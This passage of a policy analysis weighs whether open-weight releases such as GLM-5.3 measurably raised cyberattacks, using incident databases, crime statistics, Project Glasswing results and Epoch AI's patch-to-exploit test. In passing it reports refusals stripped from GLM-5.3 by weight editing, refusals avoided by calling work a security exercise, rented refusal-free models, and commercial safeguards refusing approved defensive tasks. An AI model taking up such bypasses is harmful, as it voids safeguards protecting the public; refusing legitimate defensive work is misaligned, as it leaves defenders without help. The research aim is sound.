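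The six-month periods also overlap, since the six months after Llama 3.1's release are almost the same as the six months before R1's. If Llama 3.1 had raised the number of incidents, the higher number would have become R1's baseline and made R1 look harmless.

### What the entries leave out

Judging by the titles of those 122 entries, the database can contribute little to a comparison of open and closed models. Twenty-one titles name a chatbot or model, such as ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini, none of them open-weight. Only one gives a version, GPT-4o. The full records may contain more detail, but a journalist can usually name a model only if the user, the police or the company has identified it. The victim of a cloned voice on the telephone, for example, has no way of knowing which model produced it.

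The release of a language model would have little effect on many of the incidents in the database. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies 329 of its 426 malicious-use incidents as fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. According to the repository, systems that generate images, voices or video account for around half of all reported incidents.

Cyberattack entries are the most relevant to the time-window argument, but Atherton lists only five under cybersecurity and malicious use for February to April 2026. If the next quarter had ten, the difference could easily be chance. The number would have to triple, to about 15, for a standard test to find a statistically significant increase.

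Entries also differ widely in scale. One in the May to July batch concerns scammers who used a fake picture of a missing puppy to ask its owners for a vet's fee. Another covers an investment-scam network spread across 15,500 web domains. Each counts as one incident, so the count might not change even if a release allowed a large criminal network to double its business.

The OECD's monitor has the opposite problem, because one event can produce several entries. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD says later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A serious breach can stay in the news for months as victims come forward and investigators publish their findings, so the monitor may count it repeatedly.

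Press interest in AI also rises when a well-known model is released, as it did worldwide with R1. If journalists then mention AI in 15 per cent of their fraud stories instead of 10, the monitor could record 50 per cent more AI fraud even if crime has not changed.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) avoids part of this difficulty by measuring each theme's share of coverage. But shares can't show whether harm is growing. If stories about deepfakes triple and stories about cyberattacks double, the share about cyberattacks may fall.

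### Fraud, phishing, ransomware and exploited flaws

General crime statistics count crimes whether or not AI was involved, so researchers using them don't have to decide what counts as an AI incident. But they do have to distinguish any effect of a model release from the effects of everything else that influences crime.

Victims reported losses of $4.2 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2020, $6.9 billion in 2021, $10.3 billion in 2022 and $12.5 billion in 2023, so annual growth before Llama 3.1 ranged from 21 to 64 per cent. Growth at those rates would have put 2024 losses between $15.2 billion and $20.5 billion. The actual figure was $16.6 billion, which is within that range. If open-weight models had added a billion dollars in losses, that would be a serious harm, but it could not be distinguished from the trend.

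Phishing counts allow a closer comparison because the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, publishes them quarterly. All three releases came in the first month of a quarter, so the table treats that whole quarter as coming after the release.

| Release | Phishing attacks in the two quarters before | In the two quarters from the release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.84 million | 1.92 million | Up 4% |
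| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.92 million | 2.13 million | Up 11% |
| Qwen3 | 1.99 million | 2.02 million | Up 1.5% |

All three changes are increases, but they are small for this series. The phishing count had fallen by 29 per cent and then by 11 per cent in the two half-years before Llama 3.1, so an interrupted time series would show it turning upwards just as the model came out. Someone who wanted to blame the model could present that upturn as evidence.

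There are good reasons not to believe that chart. Criminals already had models that could write a convincing email, and the count depends on how many attacks people report. By the third quarter of 2025, the count had dropped to 892,000, below the 933,000 of a year earlier, although Llama 3.1, R1 and Qwen3 were still available to download.

Ransomware payments, by contrast, appear to have fallen. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, initially estimated that victims paid about $460 million in the first half of 2024 and $354 million in the second, when Llama 3.1 was released, a fall of 23 per cent. The fall is better explained by police having disrupted the largest gang and more victims refusing to pay than by the release of Llama 3.1.

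Ransomware gangs listed more victims on their websites in 2024 than in any earlier year. A researcher could therefore report a rise in ransomware by counting listed victims, or a fall over the same months by counting payments. The gangs publish these lists as advertising, generally leave out victims who paid quickly, and sometimes invent victims or repeat old ones.

The US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities records software flaws that attackers have used. It grew by 187 flaws in 2023, about 185 in 2024 and 245 in 2025. Chance alone is unlikely to change counts of this size by more than about 20 per cent, so the increase of nearly a third in 2025 probably reflects a change in attacks or in how officials compile the list. Officials also add old flaws when new evidence turns up, so attacks on a flaw may have begun before the year it was added.

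The list is badly suited to measuring the attacks that cheap models make easier. It counts flaws rather than victims, so the total stays the same if an AI agent attacks more companies through a flaw already on the list. Breaches through flaws in a company's own applications, like those at the Korean banks, would not appear at all.

### What British officials have observed

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has counted serious incidents in 12-month periods from September to August. The figures come from the NCSC itself, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) and Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026).

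| Year to the end of August | Reports received | Incidents needing the NCSC's support | Nationally significant incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | 371 | – |
| 2024 | – | 430 | 89 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

Nationally significant incidents more than doubled in the third of these years. Llama 3.1 came out five weeks before that year began, and R1, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and gpt-oss came out during it. Someone writing in autumn 2025 could have presented the increase as the effect of open release.

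The next year's figures make that explanation hard to defend. Nationally significant incidents fell by 61 per cent and incidents needing support fell by 21 per cent, even though all the weights were still public and better open-weight models had been released. Improved defences may have hidden a lasting effect of the weights. But the total number of incidents needing support had not risen even in the year to August 2025. A handful of damaging campaigns, or a change in how staff graded incidents, would explain the figures at least as well.

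The 2026 review stops on 31 August, within days of the publication of GLM-5.3's weights, so it can't be used to confirm or contradict the rise in attacks that the NCSC reported later that autumn. For the year it covers, Constantin reports that most successful attacks used known flaws in internet-facing systems, stolen credentials or social engineering. At large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account.

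*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that when the NCSC published the review on 3 November, software makers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, NCSC officials described a rise in AI-assisted attacks. The two accounts are compatible because attacks through old weaknesses can increase without a surge in the exploitation of newly discovered flaws.

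### What they forecast

The warnings that made headlines in November were mostly predictions. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, spoke of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. According to the review, it is highly likely that by 2028 attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations. In British intelligence assessments, "highly likely" means a probability of roughly 80 to 90 per cent.

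In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks without changing what attackers want. Its separate assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, looks ahead to 2028 and draws partly on classified intelligence, so outsiders can't fully check its reasoning. In a speech reported in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, Horne predicted more specifically that attackers would probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028.

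An earlier NCSC forecast, to 2027, gives some idea of how far to trust these. The agency expected AI to make intrusions more frequent and more intense. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reports that it expected this to come from improvements to existing methods, with most attackers using off-the-shelf models. The autumn of 2026 fits that description well. British counts up to August 2026 do not show the increase, though the forecast still has a year to run.

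These forecasts concern AI in general, so they are not evidence that open weights caused harm. A ransomware attack in 2028 would confirm the NCSC's forecast whether the attacker used Claude, a self-hosted GLM model or both.

### Would a large effect show anyway?

Sceptics are right that some very large effects would be visible despite all these faults. If open-weight models had doubled the number of British incidents needing official support, the figure for the year to August 2026 would have been about 860 (twice the 430 of 2024) instead of 337, unless something else had cut attacks by more than half. Official counts can also change within weeks, as they did in the autumn when breach reports to Japan's privacy regulator rose about eightfold.

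The argument fails for smaller effects. Chance alone would hide a change of up to about 13 per cent in a yearly count of 430, and the actual count has varied by more than that. The number of incidents needing support rose by 16 per cent in the year before Llama 3.1 and fell by 21 per cent in the latest year, for reasons unconnected with any known release. A model would probably have to raise the number of serious incidents by a third or more before anyone could be confident of detecting the increase.

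Comparing reported losses with their earlier trend also fails when AI-assisted crime starts as a small part of the total. Suppose criminals using open-weight models caused 1 per cent of the losses reported to the FBI, and a release tripled that amount. This would add about $330 million to the 2024 total, too little to detect when forecasts from the earlier trend differ by more than $5 billion. Realistic AI-generated abuse images were easier to notice because specialists counted them separately and there had been hardly any before.

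### Three fields that would make the records usable

Databases could record the exact model, how it was accessed and the basis for the attribution, so that researchers could tell evidence from guesses. The table shows how these fields would apply to cases from the threat-intelligence reports, the autumn attacks and the latest batch of database entries.

| Case | Model | Access route | Basis for attribution |
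|---|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG malware | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Hugging Face's online service | The malware's own requests |
| CopyCop websites | Probably an uncensored Llama 3 8B | The network's own servers | A script shown on television, plus analysts' judgement |
| Attacks on 1,200 websites | DeepSeek and Claude Code, versions unknown | Probably hosted services | Spending on tokens |
| JADEPUFFER ransomware, July 2026 | Not named in the entry's title | Unknown | None given |

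Incident databases should let editors record the model as "unknown", because editors who had to name one would tend to put down whichever was in the news.

These fields would fit naturally in the standard form proposed in the OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025). The OECD is developing a submission process based on that framework to supplement what it collects from the news. Its monitor currently generates an entry's details from three news articles when it adds the event. That is usually too early to identify a model, because investigators may take weeks to recover an attacker's files. Someone would have to update the entry later.

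With these fields, researchers could track the share of AI-assisted attacks that used self-hosted weights. This share would be less sensitive to changes in press interest than a raw count, provided investigators did not become better at spotting one kind of model than another. Researchers would need about 200 attributed cases before a release and 200 after it to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 20 per cent. At five cyberattack entries a quarter, the AI Incident Database would take ten years to collect the first 200. Agencies that handle hundreds of incidents a year, such as the NCSC, could collect that many much sooner if their investigators filled in the same three fields.

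## What defenders did in the months before GLM-5.3

Project Glasswing is the best available test of whether defenders use a head start to reduce harm, because Anthropic deliberately gave them one. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, withheld it from general release, and gave about 50 organisations access to look for flaws in important software. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries joined the project later. The head start lasted about 20 weeks, until Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August. In tests, GLM-5.3 wrote exploits about as well as Mythos Preview.

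### What they found

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the company and its partners had already found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, whose infrastructure handles much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

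The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Glasswing uncovered at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that the company's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. About a quarter of the total had a high or critical rating. The 129,000 figure comes from a survey of only some of the partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

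Outsiders can't check most of this. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it wouldn't explain. The company has a fair reason to withhold details, because publishing them before users have installed the patches would help attackers. But Anthropic sells the model that found the flaws, and the survey figure deserves less weight than the open-source figures, which the company publishes step by step.

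### How much they fixed

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the open-source totals for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November. The May figures for checked and confirmed flaws include only flaws that Claude had rated high or critical.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 |
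| Checked by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by the maintainers | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 6 per cent of the reported flaws by May and 12 per cent by November. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the dashboard showed 421 patches in early September, within two weeks of the release of GLM-5.3's weights. About a third of the patches counted by November therefore came after that, too late to be part of the head start.

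The pace of repairs was limited by how quickly people could reproduce each flaw, write a report and design a fix. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some of them asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic says serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably excludes flaws that nobody patched. The company also acknowledges that it had not yet had time to report many of the flaws it had confirmed.

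Companies repairing their own code moved much faster. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic security tool used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. Opus 4.7 was generally available, so they did not need Mythos Preview, which was restricted.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the open-source results a "staggering failure" because Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 of the 37,966 findings as fixed. The comparison by VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, is too harsh. Most of the 37,966 were unchecked leads, and the ledger shows far fewer fixes than the dashboard. Garrity had pointed out this difference in September but could not explain it.

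VulnCheck raises stronger doubts about quality. Maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service. They concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities and rated the other six low in severity. Anthropic's 94 per cent confirmation rate covers only findings that outside firms reviewed. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the rate also includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers won't fix. Garrity also found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way.

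Software companies' patch volumes suggest that the work went well beyond open source. By late May, Palo Alto Networks had issued a release with over five times its usual number of patches, Microsoft had said that its monthly patch totals would keep growing, and Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. Martin reports that Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in the previous month.

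The patches in the Linux figure date from October, after GLM-5.3's weights were public, so many of the flaws were presumably still unpatched when attackers could first download the model. The figure is still often treated as a success for early access. Horne did not credit the patches to Glasswing, and other companies' models were also being used to search the same code, including Z.ai's, which had found flaws in the Linux kernel.

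### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments during the two weeks between announcing the model and publishing its weights. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said this was the first time, to their knowledge, that a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights.

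Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after release, so the two-week delay could help mainly by letting partners find flaws. Axios reports that Z.ai's GLM models had found over 1,000 flaws that the company considered high or critical severity, but that total was published on the day of the announcement, so it doesn't include any flaws found during the delay.

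Maintainers took about two weeks, on average, to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. If a partner discovered a flaw on the first day of the two weeks before the weights came out, the patch might have been ready only on release day, leaving no time to install it.

Z.ai's better argument, according to Baptista and Chen, was that advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, not just to organisations that a closed-model company has selected. Anthropic's restrictions did exclude people. In an October test of Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards blocked all 50 cyber tasks for users without special approval, and 46 of the 50 even for users approved for defensive work. They blocked nothing for security teams approved to carry out simulated attacks.

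### The patch gap

A flaw remains dangerous until users install the fix. The patch gap is the time between writing a fix and installing it. It consists of the wait for the developer to ship the fix and the wait for the user to update.

Mozilla publishes Firefox security fixes in the source code before it ships the version that contains them, and describes them as ordinary improvements. An attacker who recognises a security fix can work out which flaw it repairs and attack people who are still using the current version. Anthropic studied a set of Firefox patches and found a median wait of 19 days before release, which is fast. Firefox then updates itself in the background, whereas companies typically take many weeks or months to repair their systems.

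The second part can be much longer for software inside other products. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices, that would have let an attacker make a fake bank website look genuine. The library's maintainers have patched it, but each device stays vulnerable until its owner or manufacturer installs the new version.

The software industry's usual timetable for disclosing flaws also depends on attackers being slow. Researchers normally wait 90 days after finding a flaw before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. For a flaw found in June, the 90 days had not passed when GLM-5.3's weights were released.

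Glasswing could therefore increase risk for a while, even as it made software safer in the long run. Each new patch protects people who install it but also helps attackers work out how to attack those who haven't. If a model can do that work quickly, finding more flaws helps only if people also install patches faster.

### Epoch AI's test on Firefox

Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this, in an experiment meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources (Ament, Edelman and Barry, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026). According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the researchers gave the model a version of Firefox, some simple tools and everything that was public on the day that version was released. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, then left it to work alone for up to 48 hours.

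GLM-5.3 had to build a web page that would take a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. An attacker working at that speed would have more than two weeks to use the exploit during the 19-day wait for the fix to ship.

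The six successes are not independent. Attacks on the most recent versions all combined a flaw revealed by a patch with the same unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, and the fix should make similar attacks harder. The $1,000 excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including experiments to build a realistic test environment.

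GLM-5.3 failed against Google's Chrome, although Epoch AI spent about $100,000 trying. Ament and colleagues think better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall. The test also didn't include bringing victims to the malicious page or profiting from the stolen files, both of which a criminal would have to do.

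The researchers paid to use hosted copies of the model. After they described the work as a security exercise, none of the providers, including Z.ai, refused it. A criminal could therefore have run the same attack through Z.ai's service even if Z.ai had kept the weights private. The study is strong evidence that the patch gap became more dangerous in autumn 2026, but weaker evidence that open weights were the reason.

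The result is also discouraging for defenders because GLM-5.3 found a way to exploit Mozilla's software even though Mozilla was among the best-prepared software makers. Mozilla had early access to Mythos Preview, fixed hundreds of flaws and began releasing small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly.

### Which attacks did the head start prevent?

Early access gave defenders a real head start on newly discovered flaws, because attackers can't use a flaw against a system whose owner has installed the patch. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla's Holley, who argues that cheap discovery removes an old advantage attackers had, which was that they could spend months finding one bug while defenders had to worry about all of them. If so, early access gave Firefox's users some protection sooner.

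The autumn's attackers, however, mostly got in through old weaknesses that their victims could have fixed without Mythos Preview. The NCSC adds that even state-linked hackers often exploited flaws for which victims had not installed the available patch. As early as April, Chmura (2026) had predicted more attacks through known, unpatched flaws in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*.

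Supporters of Glasswing can argue that successful patching would lead to few attacks through new flaws. By November, VulnCheck had found 442 publicly recorded flaws credited to Anthropic, and attackers had used only two of them. But attackers might have ignored the rest because they were hard to exploit or because stolen passwords were easier to use, so we can't tell from this figure whether the programme greatly reduced crime or made no difference to it.

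Earlier in the autumn, Lambert made the stronger sceptical claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had come out in April, because little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. By 30 October, after a run of critical flaws that people called "Black October", Lambert largely stood by this but was nervous about it (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026). However, GLM-5.3 arrived after 20 weeks of patching, so the lack of visible change in September can't show what would have happened in April, before anyone had started patching.

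Governments prepared more slowly than software makers did. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned in June that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. In July, Britain previewed Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive AI agents. The NCSC described £60 million in funding for Cyber Shield's first phase in November, after the attacks had risen.

The evidence therefore only partly supports the preparation claim. Defenders used the time, and some software became safer, but nobody has shown that defenders suffered less damage as a result. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that Glasswing had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

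### How to measure attacks prevented

The number of flaws found is Glasswing's most quoted result, but it is a poor measure of protection. Finding a flaw prevents an attack only if the flaw is real, the maintainer patches it, users install the patch, and an attacker would otherwise have found and used it. Suppose attackers would have used 1% of the 629 flaws that open-source maintainers patched. The patches would then have prevented attacks through about six flaws, and only for users who installed them. Just one of those flaws might have given attackers access to thousands of companies, or none of the six might have given them access to anything important.

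To estimate whether attackers could have used GLM-5.3 to find the flaws that Glasswing fixed, researchers could run the model on the versions of the software that were current in April. If it rediscovered many of the flaws, attackers with the weights could probably have found them too, and the head start removed a real danger. If it found few, most of the flaws might have gone unused for years.

Researchers could get more direct evidence from decoy computers by running old and updated versions of the same program side by side and recording what attackers tried. The patch would have stopped any attack that succeeded on the old version but failed on the updated one. If no attacker tried to exploit the flaw, the patch would not have prevented any attacks so far.

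Comparing organisations would need more care, because Glasswing's early partners included large technology companies with better security than most. Researchers could compare similar organisations that joined at different times, and count break-ins through software flaws separately from break-ins with stolen passwords. Early access should reduce the first kind and barely affect the second. If both fell equally, better security in general would be the likelier explanation.

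Anthropic describes one crime that Mythos Preview helped prevent, and preventing it did not involve a software patch. The model helped staff at a partner bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

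## What it shows when no rise is seen

Because nobody can count attacks that never happened, it is also hard to interpret the months after an open release when harm does not visibly rise. There can be several causes for this, some of which support the time-window argument and some of which undermine it. Sceptics nevertheless tend to treat the absence of a visible rise as evidence that the release was safe.

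### Five explanations for a quiet period

| Explanation | What it would mean for the time-window argument |
|---|---|
| The model added no danger | Little, except that people who called this model dangerous were wrong |
| Closed models already supplied the danger | It is weaker, because criminals never had to wait for the weights |
| Misuse went unseen | Nothing, because harm may or may not have risen |
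| Attackers had not yet adopted the model | It is too early to judge |
| Preparation worked | It is right |

For GLM-5.3, the least plausible explanation for seeing no rise in harm is that the model added no danger. It came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, describes a further trial by Anthropic in which the model found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. A human expert gave the model less than an hour of attention over one day.

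Criminals were already using closed models such as Claude and Codex for simple attacks, which could explain a lack of change in those attacks. This explanation does not extend to expert exploit-writing, because few criminals could have used Mythos Preview.

Attackers may have been slow to adopt GLM-5.3, but its refusals can't have delayed them for long. Blanco reports that Anthropic, on its first attempt, removed most of them by editing the weights, using about $4,400 of computing. On one standard test, the refusal rate fell from over 90 per cent to about 3 per cent. Other developers published similar versions within days of the release. Attackers still needed hardware and tools, which could take weeks to arrange. Slow adoption also gives defenders time after the weights come out, so they have longer to prepare than the lag between closed and open models.

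Proponents of the time-window argument would like preparation to be the explanation, but they need to show that defenders did something during the window that mattered. Johnson (2026) reports in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* that security experts think long-established controls can largely contain AI-assisted hacking. If attacks failed because companies already had those controls, the window doesn't explain the failure.

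### How much silence should change anyone's mind

Suppose that nobody reports an AI-assisted attack of the kind people had warned about in the months after a release. To judge how strongly this counts against an effect of the release, compare how probable the silence would be with such an effect and without one. The result is a likelihood ratio:

LR = (1 − d × p₁) / (1 − d × p₀)

Here p₁ is the chance that such misuse happens if the release has an effect, p₀ is the chance that it happens if the release has none, and d is the chance that investigators detect the misuse and attribute it to a model. If there is an effect, the probability of a reported case is d × p₁, and the probability of no reported case is 1 − d × p₁. A ratio of 1 means that the lack of a reported case is no evidence either way. The closer the ratio is to 0, the stronger the evidence against an effect.

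The table uses invented values of 0.8 for p₁ and 0.2 for p₀. The last column shows what someone who started with even odds should believe after hearing nothing.

| Chance of detection and attribution (d) | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the release had an effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 48% |

Seeing no rise in harm halves the probability that the release had an effect if detection is good, but barely changes it if detection is poor. In both cases, the possible effect is that the release makes misuse four times as likely.

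p₁ also has to refer to the period that has passed since the release. If attackers need several months to adopt a model, the chance of misuse in the first six weeks might be only 0.3, compared with 0.2 if the release had no effect. Even with d at 0.9, the ratio is then 0.89. An observer with excellent information would have learned little, because most of any effect would be expected later.

The same reasoning applies to the releases before GLM-5.3, after which no rise in harm was seen. Most of those models were too weak to change much, so p₁ was probably close to p₀. If p₁ was 0.25 for each of five releases, with p₀ at 0.2 and d at 0.1, seeing no rise after any of them gives a combined ratio of about 0.97. Two years without a disaster is therefore very weak evidence for the sceptic's case.

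### Why self-hosting makes silence weaker evidence

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer see how people use the model. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that advises the president on technology policy, noted in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that running a model on one's own computers protects confidential data, such as medical records, but also makes misuse harder to monitor.

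Suppose that a closed model's developer catches half of the misuse on its service, and that investigators working from the victim's side can identify the model in 5 per cent of cases. Together they would identify about 52 per cent of closed-model misuse. When the attacker runs the model privately, only those investigators can identify it, so d falls to 5 per cent. With the same p₁ and p₀ as in the table, the likelihood ratio rises from 0.65 to 0.97.

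If attackers self-host, seeing no rise can even be evidence that the release had an effect. The formula uses a single value of d, but a release may move attackers from services where companies can see them to private machines where nobody can. Suppose investigators would catch 90 per cent of misuse if the release had no effect, because the misuse would happen on closed services, but only 10 per cent if it had one, because the attackers would be self-hosting. The ratio is then 0.92 divided by 0.82, or about 1.12, so seeing no rise would make an effect slightly more likely. A fall in the misuse that AI companies report after a strong open release therefore does not necessarily mean that total misuse has fallen.

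Users can also avoid a vigilant developer without self-hosting. In the October 2026 podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, Lambert (2026) discusses companies that rent out models with the refusals already removed. Such a company could watch for abuse, but it sells to customers who don't want their requests refused.

Some of the most harmful uses would be the hardest to detect. Saxe expected attackers to use open-weight models to search privately for unknown software flaws, and to run long romance and investment scams with little human supervision. A criminal who finds a flaw may keep it secret for months, and the victim of a scam seldom learns whether a person or a model wrote the messages.

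A well-kept count of all breaches includes those that involved an AI model, even if investigators never identified the model. A flat total is therefore better evidence against a rise in harm than a lack of cases attributed to open-weight models. However, it is evidence only against a rise large enough to stand out from ordinary variation.

### Lambert's prediction

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, made the best-known argument from silence. He had already taken a position in April 2026, before there was any evidence. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, he used *Interconnects* to criticise what he called "misguided open-weight fearmongering", the argument that the world's digital infrastructure would not be ready in time for an open-weight version.

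Z.ai then published GLM-5.3, a model that could test it. noze's *GLM-5.3* dates the release of the weights to 25 August, three days ahead of Z.ai's own deadline. Six weeks later, on 6 October, Lambert wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the capability threshold that made people fear Mythos, and that there was little public evidence that much had changed. In his view, the people issuing warnings had "effectively been making a falsifiable prediction" that current open-weight models would cause substantial, unprecedented harm, and the evidence suggested they would be wrong.

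He had reason to say that the warnings were about more than a gradual increase in crime. Lambert later collected examples, including the podcaster Rob Wiblin's statement in April that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had written that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe" if such capabilities spread. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted chaos because attackers could exploit unknown flaws in essentially all software.

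The absence of reports is fairly good evidence against a disaster on this scale. Nobody would overlook the collapse of a country's banking system or power grid, so d is close to 1 even if investigators never learn which model the attackers used. Someone who had thought such a disaster 80 per cent likely within six weeks with the weights public, and 1 per cent likely otherwise, should have revised that view substantially by 6 October, because the likelihood ratio is 0.2. The absence of reports was much weaker evidence against a moderate rise in ordinary attacks, which could easily go unreported for that long.

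Lambert expected that an accidental release of Mythos's weights would have clearly increased cyber incidents, but he called this an acceleration rather than a step change. The long history of failed predictions in security supports his caution. An interview with Saxe in the newsletter ChinaTalk discusses why the "cyber Pearl Harbor" that people had predicted since the early 2000s never arrived.

He also made an argument about defenders that suggests another reason why no rise might be seen. Open models might help attackers and defenders by similar amounts, so total harm could stay about the same even if a release changed a lot. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 during its security breach after a commercial frontier model refused to help. According to Axios, the security company Graphistry called GLM-5.2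 the first open-weight model it had tested that it would recommend for cybersecurity work of near-frontier quality. Fasano and colleagues warned that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious actors could do, but even they accepted that it could also help defenders.

If this balancing explains why no rise in harm was seen, delaying the release of the weights would have withheld a useful tool from defenders and prevented little net harm. This possibility is a more serious challenge to the time-window argument than the claim that the model was harmless.

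### Replies to Lambert

Attackers and defenders can't use the same tool equally well, at least for now. Martin reports an argument by Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, that attackers find automation easier because an attack either works or fails. Defenders often have no such clear signal, and they work on systems in use. An AI agent that installs a bad patch or blocks the wrong traffic can cause the outage it was meant to prevent, so a person has to approve its decisions. But the NCSC's annual review, which Martin covered in November, says that defenders keep a structural advantage because they own their systems and can change them. The two views are compatible if attackers benefit first and defenders catch up later, which is roughly what proponents of a window assume.

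Six weeks was also too short for much evidence to reach the public. One day after Lambert's post, CrowdStrike published its account of the South Korean bank breaches, in which GLM-5.3 had played a supporting role. A supporting role does not refute Lambert, but a serious attack involving GLM-5.3 had already happened when he wrote and was not yet on the public record.

On the day CrowdStrike's account came out, Blanco still found no serious attack publicly attributed to the model. He added that an attack can occur without anyone attributing it to a particular model. According to Blanco, Lambert himself said that the answer would take years and that he had much to learn about how the security world works.

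Lambert's observation that most documented attacks involved closed models is accurate, but those attacks are also much easier to detect.

The warnings were also harder to disprove than Lambert suggested. None of the three statements he quoted included a date or a count that would have to rise. Anthropic said only that the consequences "could" be severe, and a month without a visible rise in harm doesn't disprove that. When critics told Lambert that the AI safety community had never predicted a true disaster, he replied that what matters is how people hear and take in a message. That is a fair complaint about public communication, but it concedes part of the critics' point, because forecasts can only be tested against their actual wording.

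### His partial revision

By late October, a run of critical software flaws and reported hacks had made Lambert less sure. On their 25 October podcast, he and his co-host, Florian Brand, asked whether they had been wrong about open-weight models and what would change their minds.

Lambert published a follow-up five days later. His main correction was to the word "fine", which he had used to describe a world where Mythos Preview's weights were public. He admitted that he should have explained what he meant, and described a costly adjustment in which the software industry has to change how it works. He wrote that people who already expected a difficult period might still call that fine, but that the word would understate the difficulty to anyone else. He also gave more credit to members of the AI safety community who had predicted a period of instability rather than a catastrophe.

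Lambert distinguished technology companies having to work extra hard to keep people secure from public infrastructure going down. Only the second would have clearly proved him wrong. This makes his position easier to test than it was on 6 October, but many possible outcomes fall between the two. For example, hospitals could suffer many more ransomware attacks without any national system failing.

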